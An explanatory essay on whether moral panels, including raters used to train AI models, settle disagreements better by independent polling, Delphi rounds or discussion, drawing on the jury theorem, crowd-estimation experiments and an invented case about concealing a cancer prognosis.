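# Deliberation versus independent polling for settling splits on moral panels

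## What does it mean for a moral panel to split?

A moral panel is a group of people who give verdicts on moral cases because someone else needs an answer. Hospital ethics committees advise on questions such as who should take part in a decision not to resuscitate a patient. AI developers pay raters to judge which answers are right, and train their systems on those judgments. Public bodies pick citizens by lot and ask them what a policy should be.

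A moral panel agrees almost immediately on easy cases. A hard case is a described situation on which thoughtful people give different moral verdicts. The panel splits on a hard case when its members' verdicts vary too widely for any one to represent the group.

A researcher who only wants to know what people think can report the split, but someone who must write one rule has to resolve it. The overview *Hospital/clinical ethics committees' notion* includes a committee in which some members opposed telling patients and families about resuscitation decisions or involving them. The committee finally agreed on a policy that gave patients a right to be involved in all but exceptional conditions. An AI developer faces the same difficulty on a larger scale, because one instruction to an assistant governs its answers to a great many families.

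The organizer of a split panel can keep the members apart and count their verdicts, show them one another's answers, or have them talk. The best choice depends largely on why people change their verdicts when they learn what others think. They may hear a better argument or notice that they are outnumbered.

### Twelve ratings of one case

Take an invented case. A grandmother has a cancer that her doctors expect to kill her within months. Her family has decided that she should not know, and asks an AI assistant to help word messages that will keep the prognosis from her. Twelve panelists rate helping from 0 (the assistant certainly should not) to 10 (it certainly should), with 5 as the neutral point. They answer:

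10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 4, 2, 2, 1, 0

Seven are for helping and five against. The mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 3.4. Nobody gave a 5, and nine of the twelve ratings lie at least 2.5 points from the mean. A middling rule matching the mean would suit almost no one on the panel, while a rule following the majority would overrule five of the twelve.

Families do ask doctors to withhold information from patients. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 41 relatives of cancer patients in Jiangsu, China, cites a meta-analysis in which about 90% of Chinese patients wanted to know their diagnosis and 50% of relatives concealed it. The palliative physicians interviewed for *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress* named withholding information at the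 family's request more often than any other source of moral conflict. For glioblastoma, a brain cancer, *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* advises clinicians to express respect for the family's values, refuse to lie to the patient, and ask the patient how much she wants to hear and from whom. Panelists can't propose asking the patient by giving a rating from 0 to 10, but they might come up with the idea in discussion.

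Medical guideline panels use numerical thresholds to decide when they are divided. For the *Japanese society for cancer of the colon and rectum (JSCCR) guidelines 2024*, 18 members voted on each question, choosing strong or weak support, strong or weak opposition, or "not graded". An option won if it took 70% of the votes. If none did, a weak recommendation in favor passed if more than half the votes supported the proposal, strongly or weakly, and no more than 20% opposed it. The grandmother panel, with 58% for and 42% against, would fail both tests. The Japanese panel would then discuss the question again and hold a second vote.

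The committee for the *ARDS Clinical Practice Guideline 2021*, on a severe lung condition, scored drafts anonymously from 1 to 9, and members gave reasons for any score below 7. If a draft's median was under 6.5, or its scores were too spread out on a formula called the disagreement index, the committee discussed it and voted again. These cut-offs are conventions, and nothing about moral cases gives a special reason to choose 70% or 20%. But a panel needs to set a cut-off before it votes, because otherwise its organizer can declare a split whenever they dislike the result.

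### From separate verdicts to a joint one

The available procedures differ in how much contact they allow among members. In order of increasing contact, they are:

- Independent polling. The organizer collects each member's verdict before the member learns what any other member thinks.
- Feedback of numbers. The organizer shows members how the verdicts fell, without arguments, and asks them again.
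- Feedback of reasons. Members also read one another's written reasons before they answer again. A Delphi process, which is a series of anonymous questionnaires with the group's earlier answers reported back between rounds, may use numbers alone or add reasons.
- Live discussion with a private revote. Members talk under a facilitator, the person or software that runs the discussion, and each then gives a second verdict in confidence. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a survey, receives a briefing, talks in moderated small groups, questions experts, and answers the survey again in private.
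- Live discussion with a required joint verdict. Members must produce one answer together, by consensus or by vote. A citizens' assembly, a body chosen by lot that usually meets over several weekends, learns about an issue, discusses it and votes on joint recommendations.

Deliberation is any exchange of reasons among members before they give or revise a verdict, so it covers written reasons as well as talk.

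In *Deliberation and Group Disagreement*, Broncano-Berrocal and Carter distinguish three kinds of evidence that panel members can have. Members who vote without communicating have only private evidence, which is what each already knows or believes about the case. Deliberation adds shared evidence, the considerations that other members put forward, and social evidence, which is how many members stand on each side. Showing members only the vote count adds only social evidence. Shared evidence seldom comes without social evidence, because a panelist who listens to seven people argue for helping also learns that seven people support it. If that panelist then changes position, either the arguments or the number of supporters could explain the change.

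Learning how others divided on a moral question can weaken people's own judgments, even when they hear no arguments. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), 2,159 participants each judged two everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, giving a verdict and a confidence rating. One group then saw only how forum users had divided. When they answered again, 15.9% of their judgments had weakened, meaning that the person had switched sides or lost confidence, compared with 5.3% in a control group that learned nothing about other people's views. Among those who saw the split, judgments weakened 27.3% of the time for participants in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority.

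### What "settling" a split can mean

When an organizer reports that a panel has settled a case, they may mean that its members came to agree. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, distinguish agreement on which values should predominate, on what an action will bring about, and on what to do. Two panelists might both put the grandmother's peace of mind first but disagree about whether the news would destroy it. Evidence about how patients take bad news could resolve their disagreement. It would not resolve a disagreement between panelists who expect the same consequences but differ on whether deceiving her wrongs her anyway. A panel can also unanimously favor refusal for incompatible reasons, which leaves the rule-writer with little guidance for the next case.

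Settling a split can also mean that members accept a decision they still disagree with. newDemocracy's *The Role of Voting* (2019), a note from an Australian organizer of citizen deliberation, recommends looking for an answer that everyone can support "or at least live with", and voting only as a last resort. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a related state, meta-consensus, in which people still disagree but recognize the other side's values as legitimate or its beliefs as credible.

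Walker and Lovat (2022), in *The Moral Authority of Consensus*, use "consensus" for an outcome that every member finds acceptable, even if it is not what each would consider best, provided that unforced argument led to it. Other writers they discuss call much the same thing compromise. So readers cannot tell from the statement that a panel "reached consensus" whether anyone changed their mind. Walker and Lovat do exclude acquiescence, by which they mean assent out of benevolence, under coercion, or for any other reason that bypasses argument. One of the relatives in Jiangsu wanted to tell their mother about the cancer slowly but held back because the father would not allow it, so to an outsider the family would have appeared to agree.

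Finally, the organizer can record the split and decide anyway. The Japanese cancer panel did something close to this when it entered "Not graded" after a second vote failed. newDemocracy strongly encourages minority reports, in which dissenters set out their view alongside the main recommendation. *In Favour of Medical Dissensus* (2015) goes further, proposing that in end-of-life care, doctors may discuss limiting treatment with a family, and may proceed, if at least one member of the treating team endorses the decision after adequate reflection. That rule suits a choice that belongs to the family, but the twelve panelists disagree in large part about whether the choice before them belongs to the family or to the grandmother.

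Whichever of these outcomes the organizer aims for, some disagreement will usually remain when the procedure ends. This residual disagreement is easy to miss when the only published result is a joint text.

### Two ways of following a group

Suppose a panelist who gave a 2 learns that seven others favor helping, and moves to 6 without hearing an argument. This is conformity, and it has two sources. Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) defines informational influence as accepting what one gets from another person as evidence about reality. For example, the panelist may think that seven sensible people have probably noticed something she missed. The paper defines normative influence as influence to conform with another person's positive expectations, which may affect the panelist if she doesn't want to be the one holding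 up the meeting.

Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students match the lengths of lines after others had apparently given their answers. On 24 trials, those answers were unanimous and plainly wrong. Students who sat face to face with the others went along with the wrong answer 7.08 times on average, and students who answered anonymously behind partitions did so 5.92 times. In a further condition, students answered anonymously but believed that their group was competing with other groups for theater tickets. They averaged 12.47 errors, so sharing even a trivial goal with a team more than doubled the effect. Deutsch and Gerard took the errors that persisted under anonymity as a sign that people were also treating the others' answers as information.

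*Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2023) reviews earlier experiments showing that people also conform when judging moral dilemmas, even though answers to hard dilemmas can't be checked the way judgments of line length can.

It can be reasonable to follow others because they may be right. Broncano-Berrocal and Carter imagine a member who holds conclusive evidence for a view and shares it with 999 peers, all of whom still reject the view. Many philosophers who write on disagreement think this member should lose some confidence. But if the five panelists against helping switch because seven were for it, the count becomes 12–0 and the organizer learns nothing beyond what the 7–5 count showed. Deutsch and Gerard warned that group consensus is likely to be "an empty achievement" unless groups encourage members to express independent judgments.

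### Signs that reasons did the work

Suppose the twelve panelists then talk for two hours, and the vote afterward is 9–3 for helping. Four signs would suggest that the two who switched sides were persuaded by reasons, though none is decisive.

The change should survive a private revote. If the 9–3 came from a show of hands, two people may have raised theirs to be agreeable. A confidential ballot removes most of that motive, but it does not remove deference. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* notes that informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, so a panelist who merely trusted the majority will still trust it when voting in private.

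The change should also exceed retest change, which is how much answers change when people face the same question twice with no discussion in between. Retest change is large on moral cases. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people judged six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then judged them again 6–8 days later. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint. Little of this change seemed to come from reasoning. People who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again the following week, and those who reported changing their minds through thought or discussion accounted for only about 17% of the shifts.

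People's moral verdicts are least stable on hard cases. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*) asked participants up to ten times over two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs and at most 1% of the time on uncontroversial ones. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025, *Moral Change or Noise?*) found rates of 6–20% in a similar but larger study, with 404 paid participants. They point out that developers usually collect such verdicts only once, so a system may learn from an answer that the same person would not have given the next day.

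If each of the twelve people on the grandmother panel has a 14% chance of crossing, between one and two would change sides on average in a week without discussion. If they crossed independently of one another, the original majority would be tied or reversed about four times in ten. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that a panelist at 0 is as likely to cross as one at 4. Still, two crossings are weak evidence that the discussion had any effect. If chance picked the two who crossed, both would come from the smaller side about 15% of the time. A comparison panel that answers twice without talking would give a proper baseline. Even a change well above that baseline would show only that something in the discussion mattered, which could be learning how many panelists were on each side.

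A more direct sign is that verdicts depend on the quality of the arguments. An organizer could test this by giving some panels strong arguments and others weak ones for the same conclusion, then comparing how many people change their minds. Someone would have to grade the moral arguments, and graders may favor their own side. Asking the two converts what persuaded them is easier but less reliable. Chen and colleagues collected written explanations from their participants and concluded that they could not use them to distinguish conformity from resistance, selective attention and other processes.

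The last sign is that change can run against the initial majority. Headcounts pull people toward the larger side, so if the panel had moved from 7–5 for helping to 8–4 against, the initial count could not explain it. The move to 9–3 lacks this sign, but that does not count against it, because the seven may have had the better case. An organizer would need to watch many cases, and should worry if the smaller side never gains under a procedure. But the smaller side can gain through rank as well as through reasons. In one family that Hu and colleagues interviewed, the eldest uncle had the final say and refused to let anyone tell the grandmother her diagnosis. The brother who was paying for most of her treatment agreed with him, and everyone else followed.

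## Why keep the judges apart?

If someone had asked those relatives one at a time before the uncle spoke, they would have given several opinions about telling the grandmother. After he spoke, they would have repeated his. An organizer polls panel members independently to get their separate opinions.

The classic argument for separate verdicts comes from the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician Condorcet.

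### The jury theorem

The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each judge picks the correct answer with the same probability p, which is above one half. The judges are also independent: to someone who already knows the correct answer, one judge's vote gives no clue to another's. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2016), in *Voting, deliberation and truth*, give the formula for an odd number of judges n:

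P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly k judges are right. With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 21.6% and the chance that exactly two are right is 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Larger panels gain much more, provided that p is comfortably above one half:

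| Number of judges | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.51 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |

Keeping the judges apart helps because mistakes made independently tend to cancel out, so the judges who are wrong on a given question rarely outvote the rest. This holds only when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. A panel of 101 independent judges who are each wrong 60% of the time will almost always reach the wrong majority verdict.

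### When judges make the same mistake

Mistakes stop canceling out when judges share them. According to Broncano-Berrocal and Carter, opinion leaders, schools of thought, common information and communication among voters lead people to vote alike. On the grandmother panel, all twelve members might read a case summary that doesn't mention that she has twice asked her doctor for her results. The omission would push all of them toward helping the family, and adding a thirteenth panelist who read the same summary would not correct the error.

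A standard formula shows how much this costs. Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 when one judge's mistakes say nothing about another's and 1 when they always err together. If a single verdict has variance σ², the average of n independent verdicts has variance σ²/n. With correlated errors the variance is larger, at (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The panel is therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent judges:

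effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 judges are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about 9, independent judges. Recruiting more people barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 10. The formula is exact for averages and approximate for majority votes. By that approximation, if each of the 100 judges is right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 98% if the judges were independent.

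Polling people separately prevents them from being influenced by one another's verdicts, but those verdicts can still be correlated because people read the same summary of the case or had similar upbringings. An organizer who wants independence in Condorcet's sense also has to recruit people with different backgrounds, and perhaps have more than one writer describe the case.

Independence can also conflict with competence, the theorem's other requirement, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems*. A good briefing, for example, makes judges better informed but gives them all the same information. Suppose a briefing raises each judge's accuracy from 60% to 70% but introduces a correlation of 0.1. By the approximation above, 11 briefed judges would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 75% for 11 unbriefed, independent ones. With 101 judges, the briefing would lower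 the figure from 98% to about 90%. So a panel of a dozen has more to gain from better-informed members than from perfect independence, but the reverse is true of a very large poll.

### What happens when people see one another's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested the value of independence on 144 students in Zurich, in 12 sessions of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated facts about Switzerland, such as its population density and the number of murders registered in 2006. They answered each question five times. Between rounds, depending on the question, they saw the group's average, every answer, or nothing about the others' answers. The researchers paid for accuracy, not for agreement, so students had no financial reason to follow the group unless they thought it knew better.

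When students could see others' answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. (Lorenz and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the estimates because a few enormous guesses would otherwise have dominated.) Students still grew more confident. Their answers also tended to shift so that the true value lay nearer the edge of the group's range and farther from the middle.

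The paper uses an identity that shows why this matters to an organizer. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Suppose two judges estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. They first say 80 and 140, so their average is 110 and the truth lies between their answers. They then compare notes and say 105 and 115. Each judge is now closer to the truth, but the average is still 110, so the organizer, who could have averaged the first pair of answers, has gained nothing. The organizer also now sees two people agreeing on a range that excludes the truth.

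### Networks and small groups

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, replied that the harm depends on who sees whose estimates. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, a centralized network or a control condition, and compared their first numerical estimates with their revised ones. In decentralized networks, group estimates became more accurate even though people's answers grew more alike. In centralized networks, they tended to become less accurate. Many people in a centralized network adjust toward the same well-connected person, so that person's error spreads instead of canceling out. When everyone has equal influence, the average can improve if the people who are furthest off revise their estimates the most.

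Later work makes it harder to turn this result into a rule. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a network's structure depends on how the first estimates are distributed. An organizer would therefore need to know something about the panel's initial errors before deciding whether to let members see each other's answers.

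Participants in Lorenz's experiment saw numbers but never talked, whereas Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, let people discuss. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 audience members wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

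The main analysis used the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete answers. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave 49.2% less error than averaging all 1,400 individual first estimates. On the questions that nobody discussed, averaging the second answers reduced error by less than 3%, so a second chance to think does not explain the gain.

It is less certain what the groups did in their minute. Their agreed answers were more accurate than those produced by any of seven simple rules for combining the members' first estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. In a follow-up, 100 students rated descriptions of how they had reached agreement, and "we shared arguments and reasoned together" scored highest, with an average of 7.7 out of 10. But people may well prefer to remember having reasoned, and the students also gave between 6 and 7 to having followed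 whoever sounded confident.

Navajas and colleagues found an advantage from discussion only when they averaged the answers of three or more groups that had not heard one another, so their study does not show that independence is dispensable. One group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five separate estimates, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than that of ten. Discussion brought people within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart, so their remaining errors could still cancel. On this evidence, sixty panelists would do better in twelve separate groups than in one.

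### When talking tracks the truth as well as voting

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad study the same question with a mathematical model. Each group member has a first-order reliability, the chance of judging correctly, and a second-order reliability, the skill at estimating how reliable the others are. Members vote, see the votes, revise their beliefs and vote again until they agree.

Members revise their views using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence. Suppose a member thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, then sees three colleagues vote for it. If she believes that each is right 60% of the time, each vote multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Her odds rise from 0.43 to 1.45, or a probability of 59%, so she changes her vote. Members also get better at judging one another's reliability in each round, which is how the model represents the effect of hearing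 people argue.

If all members are equally reliable, better than chance, and good at recognizing this in one another, discussion leads them to whatever the initial majority thought. It is then exactly as accurate as a vote, and its only advantage is that everyone endorses the result. If members differ in reliability, discussion can beat a simple majority vote, because people learn whom to trust. In one simulation, two thirds of the members were right 60% of the time and the rest were right 75% of the time. With 15 members, discussion did better only when their initial skill at judging one another was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 33 members, 0.4 was enough, and voting did better below those levels.

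The film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury begins 11–1 for conviction and ends up acquitting, inspired the model. That reversal can't happen in the model if the members are equally reliable. A lone juror would have to be right about 99% of the time to outweigh eleven who are each right 60% of the time. The juror in the film wins by pointing out things the others missed, but the model contains no arguments. Its members change their minds only because of how others vote, which is a discriminating kind of conformity. The model also treats every round of votes as new independent evidence, even though votes after the first round already reflect earlier ones. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad concede that this independence assumption is questionable for real discussions. The model therefore shows that a group can do well by deferring to the right people, but leaves open whether exchanging reasons does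 any better.

Broncano-Berrocal and Carter think the choice between deliberating and voting depends on what the group wants. If it wants only the truth, they consider Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's rough tie between the two methods a fair starting point, but list ten complications of real discussions, including members who never disclose what they know. Groups tend to discuss information most members already have, and can overlook a decisive fact that only one member knows. Experiments that Broncano-Berrocal and Carter review suggest that members share more of what they know when they disagree at the outset, which is encouraging for split panels.

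A group may also want its view to rest on the best evidence that any member has. In one of their examples, all but one of a group of doctors favor treatment A based on a physical examination, but the other doctor has conclusive trial evidence for treatment B. A majority vote would choose A despite that evidence. Discussion also works better if the group wants to understand why its answer is right, because a vote count doesn't include the reasons behind the votes.

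Independent polling has the advantage over deliberation if the group wants to treat its members fairly as sources of knowledge. Listeners can discount a speaker out of prejudice, as when jurors give a woman's view less weight than that of an equally competent man. Panelists who never hear one another can't do this, and each verdict counts equally. But a poll that records only verdicts gives a panelist who has nursed dying relatives one vote and no chance to explain what she learned.

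### A recent comparison of voting, discussion and forced consensus

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) compared several of these procedures on questions with known answers. The 507 human participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar area of science or technology, such as nuclear fusion or supersonic aircraft. In most conditions, they then read a debate in which two copies of an AI model defended opposite statements, and chose again. Some then discussed the question for 3–10 minutes in an online chat with one to three other participants and a neutral coordinator, and chose a third time.

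Among participants who had a discussion, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, though this gain was not statistically significant. After they talked, accuracy was 62.2%. During the discussion, 4.7% of participants switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 5.5% switched from right to wrong. Those who had started with a mistaken view of the general topic were right 48% of the time both before and after talking, but their average confidence rose from 63 to 68 out of 100. Lorenz's students had also become more confident without becoming more accurate as a group.

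To study voting, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three, who never communicated. The majority in these groups was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. These gains mostly reflect the effect of reading the debate, although Carro and colleagues rank voting as the best of their group procedures. Individuals who had talked were right 62.2% of the time, almost the same as the unweighted majority of people who hadn't, so it is fair to conclude that the chat added nothing, but not that voting beat it.

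The study tested forced consensus only on panels of AI models. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, instructions gave some copies true background beliefs and others false ones. Requiring these panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels with a better-informed majority, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Copies in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25.1% when it did not. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas. Three copies of one model are an extreme case of judges with shared errors, so a consensus requirement may do less harm to panels of people. Still, the effective-number formula would predict this difference between identical and varied judges.

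### Moral cases have no answer key

In all of these experiments, someone could look up the right answer. In a book chapter also titled *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the theorem's main metaphysical assumption is that an objectively correct alternative exists. Many philosophers think moral questions have correct answers. If so, the theorem could apply to the grandmother's case, but an organizer couldn't know which column of the table the panel belongs in.

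The panel split 7–5 for helping the family. If its members are independent and each is right 60% of the time on such cases, every vote for helping multiplies the odds that helping is right by 1.5, and every vote against divides them by 1.5. Even starting odds then become a 69% chance that helping is right. If each member is right 40% of the time, the same vote implies a 31% chance.

A bigger poll would not show which side is right. If 1,000 people split 580–420, people may be right 58% of the time on this case, in which case the majority is correct, or 42% of the time, in which case the minority is. For a factual question, the organizer could check the judges' record on similar questions, but there is no agreed list of correctly answered moral dilemmas to check against. Without one, nobody can measure how correlated a panel's moral errors are either, although people raised in the same society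 at the same time very likely share some.

The replies to the case for independence lose just as much force on moral questions. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general knowledge, where it is easy to tell whether a group was right. Some of them later had small groups discuss contested moral questions, where they could measure how often people agreed but not whether they were correct. Carro and colleagues left out questions without a verifiable answer because a change of belief on such a question would not show that anyone's judgment had improved. The group members Hartmann and Rafiee Rad describe do well by learning whom to trust, which is hard on a moral question if nobody has a track record, so a panelist may end up trusting whoever speaks well.

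The argument does fully apply to the factual questions in the grandmother's case, such as how often patients in her position guess the truth anyway and how they feel about it later. An organizer can poll panelists on these questions separately, average their estimates and compare them with research. The evidence on crowds does not bear directly on whether deceiving her would wrong her.

### An accurate record of who thinks what

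Many philosophers doubt that there are moral facts for a panel to discover. If they are right, a majority can't be correct or mistaken in Condorcet's sense. But a poll can still be accurate or inaccurate about what each panelist thinks and, if the panel is a random sample, about how opinion divides in the population. Keeping the panelists independent helps make the poll accurate.

Discussion before the first poll makes people in the same room more alike, so their answers are less informative about anyone outside it. Carro and colleagues therefore treated each chat room as a unit in their statistical tests. Lorenz and colleagues expected people to follow one another even more on matters of opinion than they did on questions about Swiss statistics, although their experiment did not test this. For people in separate rooms, the effective-number formula still works if the number of people per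 room replaces n in the denominator. If 100 people talk in ten rooms of ten before anyone polls them, and verdicts within a room have a correlation of 0.3, then as a sample of public opinion they are equivalent to about 100/3.7, or 27, people who answered alone.

An organizer can poll panelists first and hold a discussion afterward, but can't get independent verdicts from people who have already talked. Without the first count, nobody can tell whether a 9–3 result began as 7–5 or as 3–9. That count also matters to the five panelists who opposed helping. If they later give way, there is still a record that the panel was once closely divided, and a rule-writer may want to allow for exceptions.

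Separate polling keeps panelists from influencing each other's answers, but it can't correct for the wording of the case or for the way people's answers shift from week to week. It also records only first thoughts. An AI developer that polls people separately about the grandmother's family would learn how many want its assistant to help, but not how many would still want that after hearing from a patient whose family had kept a diagnosis from her.

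## Does a Delphi process work through reasons or through the majority?

In a Delphi process, panelists exchange answers anonymously in writing, so an organizer can get their second thoughts without putting them in a room where a senior member can speak first. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced its central feature, repeated questioning with feedback, in 1953 at RAND, a California research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In their 1963 paper, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, they described the aim as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

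In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) criticized ordinary meetings for three reasons. The person who talks most sways the group, although talkativeness has little to do with knowledge. Much of the conversation serves members' own interests and does little to solve the group's problem. Members also feel pressure to conform. Anonymity weakens some of these influences, but Delphi panelists can still see where the majority stands.

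### How the rounds work

In the first round, each panelist answers alone, as in an independent poll. The organizer then sends everyone a summary of the answers (the median, or middle answer, and a measure of spread), the reasons panelists gave, or both, and each panelist keeps or changes their answer. After the last round, the organizer usually takes the median or mean as the group's answer. Some later methods, such as the IDEA protocol, add a discussion between rounds of private answers.

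*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes rounds that continue until answers hardly change. Under this rule, a panel that divides 7–5 twice in a row, with the same people on each side, stops while still split. Other organizers fix the number of rounds in advance or stop once enough members agree. Stopping at agreement is risky because people's moral ratings drift from week to week even without feedback, so a panel that is asked repeatedly could reach the required count by chance.

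Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires that relies on the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the answers. The organizer invites panelists outside this range to defend or reconsider their answers. Suppose a panel of twelve gives six 8s, three 7s, a 2 and two 1s. The range runs from 4.5 to 8, so only the three dissenters have to explain themselves. This lets the panel hear the minority's reasons, but it also makes dissent more work than agreement, since a tired panelist can avoid writing anything by moving to 5.

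### Two second rounds with the same result

The twelve panelists judging the grandmother's case gave first ratings with a median of 6.5. In the first of two hypothetical versions of the next round, the organizer reports only the median, and each panelist moves their rating halfway toward it, rounding to a whole number.

In the other case, the organizer circulates anonymous reasons and no numbers. One panelist writes that the grandmother may have people to say goodbye to, and that this persuades her against helping. Another writes that without the assistant's help, the relatives may tell a cruder lie. Some panelists find one of these reasons decisive, and others don't change their view.

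| Panelist | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After seeing the median | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| After reading reasons | 4 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The two second rounds contain the same ratings in a different order. In both, the standard deviation falls from 3.4 to 1.8, the median stays at 6.5, and the panel ends with seven members for helping, four against and one neutral. An organizer who publishes only these figures can't tell the two versions apart.

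Individual panelists responded very differently in the two versions. When they saw the median, nobody changed sides, and the correlation between first and second ratings was 0.99. When they read reasons, A and B turned against helping, I and L came to favor it, and the correlation was only 0.06. Opinion mixing, which is how much people's rank order changes between two surveys, was almost absent in the first version and very high in the second.

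An organizer who links each panelist's ratings across rounds can at least use high mixing to rule out the simplest explanation, that everyone moved slightly toward the middle. High mixing does not prove that reasons changed the ratings, since careless or unstable answers would also produce it. Giving each panelist a code number is enough to link the ratings while preserving anonymity.

### What moves people between rounds

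Real panels usually converge. In Dalkey's RAND experiments, reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), a wide spread of first answers generally narrowed with each round. It is harder to tell whether people converge for good reasons, and most of the evidence concerns accuracy on factual questions.

Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, found that Delphi groups did better than statistical groups, which combine separate answers without feedback, in 12 studies, worse in two and about equally well in two. Delphi groups did better than groups that talked freely in five studies, worse in one and about equally well in two. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures. They also warned that the typical laboratory version differs from the method its inventors conceived, so these results are weaker evidence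 about a panel of experts who spend weeks on a question.

A group can become more accurate without exchanging reasons. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100 and three people estimate it at 100, 130 and 160. The organizer reports only the median, 130. If the person who said 100 knows the subject and keeps that estimate, while the person who said 160 was guessing and changes to 130, the group's average improves from 130 to 120. The improvement depends on people who are wrong being more willing to change their estimates than people who are right.

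Dalkey found some support for this account in experiments with 14 groups of university students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 general-knowledge questions. How much people changed their answers depended not only on their distance from the group's median but also on their distance from the truth. More often than not, anonymous feedback made group estimates more accurate and face-to-face discussion made them less accurate.

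On a moral case, the closest substitute for knowledge of the subject is confidence. If the five panelists against helping are more confident than the seven in favor, a median-only round may pull the panel toward refusal, whether or not the five have better reasons. This assumes that less confident panelists change their ratings more, and the evidence for that is mixed. Bolger and colleagues cite an earlier study of forecasts about Australian rules football in which less confident panelists changed their minds more often, but they found no such effect in their own experiment. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright add that panelists may read a colleague's confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise. Anonymity does not prevent this if someone writes "there is no doubt whatever" next to their rating.

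According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), Rowe, Wright and McColl found in 2005 that people became more accurate with either statistics or arguments as feedback than with no feedback, so arguments were not necessary for the gain. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports substantial social influence in a multiple-choice experiment modeled on Delphi, even though participants saw only summaries of one another's answers.

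Other findings suggest that reasons also have an effect. Bolger and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Von Swol and Sniezek in which people were much more likely to accept advice that came with reasons. Written reasons had more effect than reasons given face to face. This is encouraging for Delphi, which relies on writing, although reasons can make advice more persuasive without making it better.

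McColl (2010), in *Some influences upon revisions of judgment*, proposed a test of whether people evaluate the reasons they receive. Some participants get only a number as advice, and others get a number with supporting reasons. If both groups revise their answers equally, McColl argues, people are probably conforming to whatever advice is available. He concluded from six studies that people have trouble telling good advice from poor and tend to move toward both. But equal average revision is not conclusive, because reasons might lead some people to revise more and others less, leaving the average unchanged.

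Bolger and colleagues tested how reasons and majorities affect people's forecasts. They asked 252 people to make ten yes-or-no forecasts about current events, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. After each forecast, participants saw between 6 and 18 other answers, each with a reason. The researchers always arranged these answers so that two thirds contradicted the participant. In some conditions, all the answers on one side gave versions of the same reason, and in others they gave three different reasons.

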